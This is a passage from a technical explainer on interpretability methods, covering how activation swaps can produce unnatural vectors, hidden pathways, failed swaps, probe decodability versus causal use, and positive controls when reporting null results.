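Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that a swap can easily produce a vector the network never produces naturally. Suppose a network's vectors have two numbers each and always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that if the natural vectors fill a convex region, swapping between some pair of inputs will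 give a vector outside it, unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

They also measured the effect in language models, using swaps of binding markers, reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and subspace swaps learned with a version of DAS. In all three cases, the edited vectors were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural vectors were from each other.

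An unnatural vector can still be harmless. Later weights may ignore the direction in which it is unusual, or they may use only the sign of a value. If a value of 4 normally accompanies some other fact and the swap replaces it with 1, the combination is new, but a network whose output depends only on the sign gives the same result. Whether the unusual vector matters also depends on the claim being tested, because it may change what an intermediate layer computes without changing the final output.

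Harm arises when the new combination activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind but affects the output after the edit. A related problem can occur even when every part of the network is active on natural inputs. In an example from the paper's appendix, a layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and the network's decision depends on the sign of $y$. For every natural input, $h_1 = h_2$, so the first two values cancel and only the other two matter. The base vector is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source vector is (3, 3, −1, −1).

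| Values copied from the source | New vector | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| second | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |
| third and fourth | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| first and second | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 |

Copying the second value alone gives exactly the source's output, which wrongly suggests that this value influences the decision on natural inputs. Two checks reveal the mistake. Copying the first and second values together has no effect, because they cancel again. The other check is to try a different source, such as (3, 3, 1, 1), whose own output is 1. Copying its second value into the base still gives −1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

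In their main example of a hidden pathway, a small network assigns a vector to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. Steering a class B vector by adding the average difference between the classes makes the network assign it to class A, but only because it activates a hidden unit that is zero for every natural vector. The edit can also have delayed effects. An extra signal from the context, too weak to change the class of any natural input, switches the edited vector to a third class, C. An experimenter who tested the edit in only one context would miss this.

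Grant and colleagues propose checking such an edit by moving the vector to the nearest point between natural class-A vectors. In their example, the effect then disappears, which they take to confirm that it came from the hidden pathway. But that point is the average of the two natural class-A vectors, where all three units are zero, so the network doesn't assign it to class A either. The check also removes the effect for the other class-B vector, whose edit worked through a unit that is active for natural class-A inputs. A failed check is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the effect came from a hidden pathway.

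Their remedy is to add a term, the *counterfactual latent loss*, to the DAS training objective. For each swap, the experimenter finds natural inputs that have the combination of values the swap is meant to produce, averages their vectors, and penalises the distance between this average and the swapped vector. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped vectors closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, a version of the loss that applies only to the causal subspaces cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with and without it. This version also helped the learned directions transfer to new classes.

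The remedy reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell them apart. The remedy also needs natural inputs with the intended combination. These are easy to write for the coin story, where the start and the move can vary freely, but they don't exist for a board that no game can reach.

### Testing for a hidden pathway

Measuring how far the new vector is from natural ones might catch harmful swaps. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways do nothing on the test sentences but can become active when an intervention pushes later activations outside their usual range. Switching them off shows which successful interventions depended on them.

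The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". A useful distance measure should usually be larger for a success that needed a planted pathway than for one that didn't. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural vector was larger only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

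A more elaborate measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Its scores ranged from 28% to 82% across models and tasks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score a language model's answers, flags patched activations by this distance. It then labels a flagged swap harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score. A swap that works for the right reason also has a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish it from a harmful one.

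In their own test, Liu and Chen repeat the swapped run while keeping each neuron in later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same output. If the answer loses much of its lead, it depended on unusual activity. This test ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82% to 100% of the time when individual neurons left their usual range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the figure was 39% to 70% on the three larger models.

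They then applied the test to models without planted pathways. In every model, neurons outside their range contributed no more than a typical answer's lead to any successful whole-vector swap. This is reassuring for the simplest kind of swap, but the test has limits. With planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved unusual single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations. The tasks were also simple, and the test covered only feed-forward neurons at the last token, not attention.

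### When the swap moves another variable

A swap can have a large, repeatable effect on the output and still provide little evidence about the variable it is named after. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, for example, the researchers replaced the layer-20 vector from just before Qwen3.5-4B mentions one candidate answer in its reasoning with the vector from just before it mentions another. Both vectors come from the same piece of reasoning, so there is no second input.

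| Vector copied | Next mention is the source's candidate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0% |
| from just before the other candidate | 70.0% |
| from a random position | 8.6% |
| noise of the same length | 0.3% |

Copying a vector from another mention of the *same* candidate left the next mention unchanged in 98.2% of cases, so the candidate's identity matters, not just the change of position. The final answer changed in only about 2 of the 397 swapped cases, hardly more than with no swap. An experimenter who measured only the next mention would miss this and might conclude that the vector holds the model's current choice of answer.

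The researchers call the experiment exploratory and point out that a vector just before a word must contain whatever the model needs to produce that word. They also didn't decide in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

Both positions belong to the same reasoning, which leads to one final answer. If both vectors also encoded that answer, the swap would leave it unchanged. The experiment suggests that changing which candidate the model mentions next rarely changes its conclusion, but it can't show that the layer-20 vector lacks the conclusion. Showing that would require a source vector from a different problem with a different final answer.

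One can generally check a swap by measuring several outputs afterward, including some that should stay the same. In the key story, the experimenter could ask where the key is, who moved it, and which box the story mentions last. If a swap labeled "location of the key" also changes the answer to the last question, it may be transferring information about which box was mentioned last.

### When a swap fails although the model uses the state

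A failed swap has at least three explanations that are compatible with the model using the variable.

| Explanation | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| another copy remains | the model reads the old value from a different token or layer | swap all the suspected copies together |
| later layers restore the old value | attention brings it back from tokens the swap didn't touch | read the variable again a few layers later, then repeat the swap at each higher layer |
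| the swap replaced only one of two matching parts | a new pointer no longer fits the old address, or the reverse | swap the pointer and the address together |

Othello-GPT's repair of edited discs is an example of the second row. The visibility swaps on Llama fit the last row, though they don't prove it.

Spare copies and matching parts, such as a pointer and an address, can produce the same results: each single swap fails and the combined swap works. Removing the parts one at a time in an ordinary run helps to distinguish the two cases. Removing either of two spare copies should leave the answer intact, while removing either the pointer or the address should break the lookup.

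### Depth, distance and the last open bracket

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) show why such checks matter in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small transformers to continue sequences such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The base task has 20 types of bracket, and the networks have two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with one attention head per layer.

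Three variables describe the state. *Depth* is the number of open brackets, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. *Distance* is how far apart two tokens are in the nested structure. The *top of the stack* is the last bracket still open. Probe predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with depth and 0.35 with distance. A probe identified the type of the top bracket perfectly, and the head in layer 1 gave that bracket at least 98% of its attention when the model predicted the closing bracket.

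The researchers removed the probes' directions from the residual stream, and separately blocked attention to the top bracket. These interventions are not swaps because they have no source run. The table shows the change in accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. The figures for blocking attention come from harder versions of the task, with deeper nesting or more types of bracket.

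| Intervention | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 |
| remove 2 random directions | −19.7 |
| remove 8 distance directions | −1.5 |
| remove 8 random directions | −48.5 |
| remove 32 distance directions | −45.8 |
| remove 32 random directions | −75.1 |
| block attention to the top bracket | −96.7 |
| block attention to a random token | −1.4 |

Removing the depth directions had no effect on the harder tasks either. The paper concludes that the networks use the top of the stack, and that depth and distance are readable but not causally necessary.

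In one swap, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong closing bracket, then copied in vectors from the intact sequence at the closing position. Copying before layer 1's attention step restored none of the network's preference for the correct bracket, and copying after it restored all of that preference. They note that the second result is guaranteed, because no attention step remains to bring in information from other positions. The failure before the attention step is informative because it means that the bracket type had not yet reached the closing position.

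Results in their appendix complicate the conclusion about the probes' directions. When the researchers removed 8 to 32 of the probe's directions from the attention head's queries and keys, the share of attention on the top bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also caused a large drop, so both contribute to the match.

The conflict may arise from where the researchers removed the directions. The probes read vectors from the final layer's output. If the researchers removed the directions there too, the removal came after the last attention step, too late to affect where the head attended. The result would then be a false negative about the earlier computation. The researchers accept that the directions help compute the attention pattern, so "readable but unused" is too strong a description of them.

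In a second task, the researchers trained four networks to make a verb agree with its subject. When they blocked attention from the verb to the subject in layer 1, three of the networks could only guess. The fourth still worked because it had an alternative route through layer 0, and it failed when the researchers blocked both layers. Someone who had trained only this network and tested only layer 1 could have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't need to attend to the subject.

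### How to report a null result

An unchanged output is informative only if the experiment could have changed it. A *positive control* tests this with an intervention that ought to work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* describes an experiment that steered a model along a direction from a probe. Its positive control, chosen beforehand, was steering at the position of the final answer, which should have been able to change that answer. It did so in none of 400 cases, so the paper reports the steering experiment as uninterpretable rather than as evidence that the direction has no role.

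In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that assigned a task to each of several entities, followed by distracting words, and asked them to name one entity's task. When Pythia-1.4B was wrong, the researchers steered it towards the answer a probe had read from its activations. As a positive control, they steered it towards the correct answer.

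| Training step | Errors | Fixed by steering to the correct answer | Fixed by steering to the probe's answer | Fixed by a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |

At step 8,000, the intervention fixed most errors with the correct target, so the weaker result with the probe can't mean that steering at that layer has no effect. At step 1,000, even the correct target fixed only 9 of 324 errors, so the probe's low figure there is almost no evidence about whether its reading was right.

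The easiest positive control for a swap is to copy the vectors at every token from the first difference between the two texts onwards, all at the same layer. In a model that attends only to earlier text, this must reproduce the source's answer, whatever the mechanism. If it doesn't, the code or the matching of tokens is faulty. Once the control works, the experimenter can leave out tokens step by step until the effect disappears. If the model stores the variable at several tokens, the control also changes all the copies together, which swapping one token at a time does not do.

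The report of a null result should list the layers and tokens tested, both separately and in combination, because the result doesn't establish whether swaps at other layers, tokens or combinations would have an effect. It should also give the largest effect the sample could have missed. If the swap changes the output in none of 80 pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

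Suppose that in the key story, copying every vector from the box's colour onwards changes the answer from "red" to "blue" in all 80 pairs, while copying only the vector at the second "key" changes none of them at any layer. The experimenter can then say that replacing this vector alone rarely or never changes the answer on such stories. The model may still store the key's location in that vector and also elsewhere. If copying the vector at the second "key" together with the first sentence's vectors changes the answer, but copying the first sentence's vectors alone does not, then the vector at "key" does contribute.
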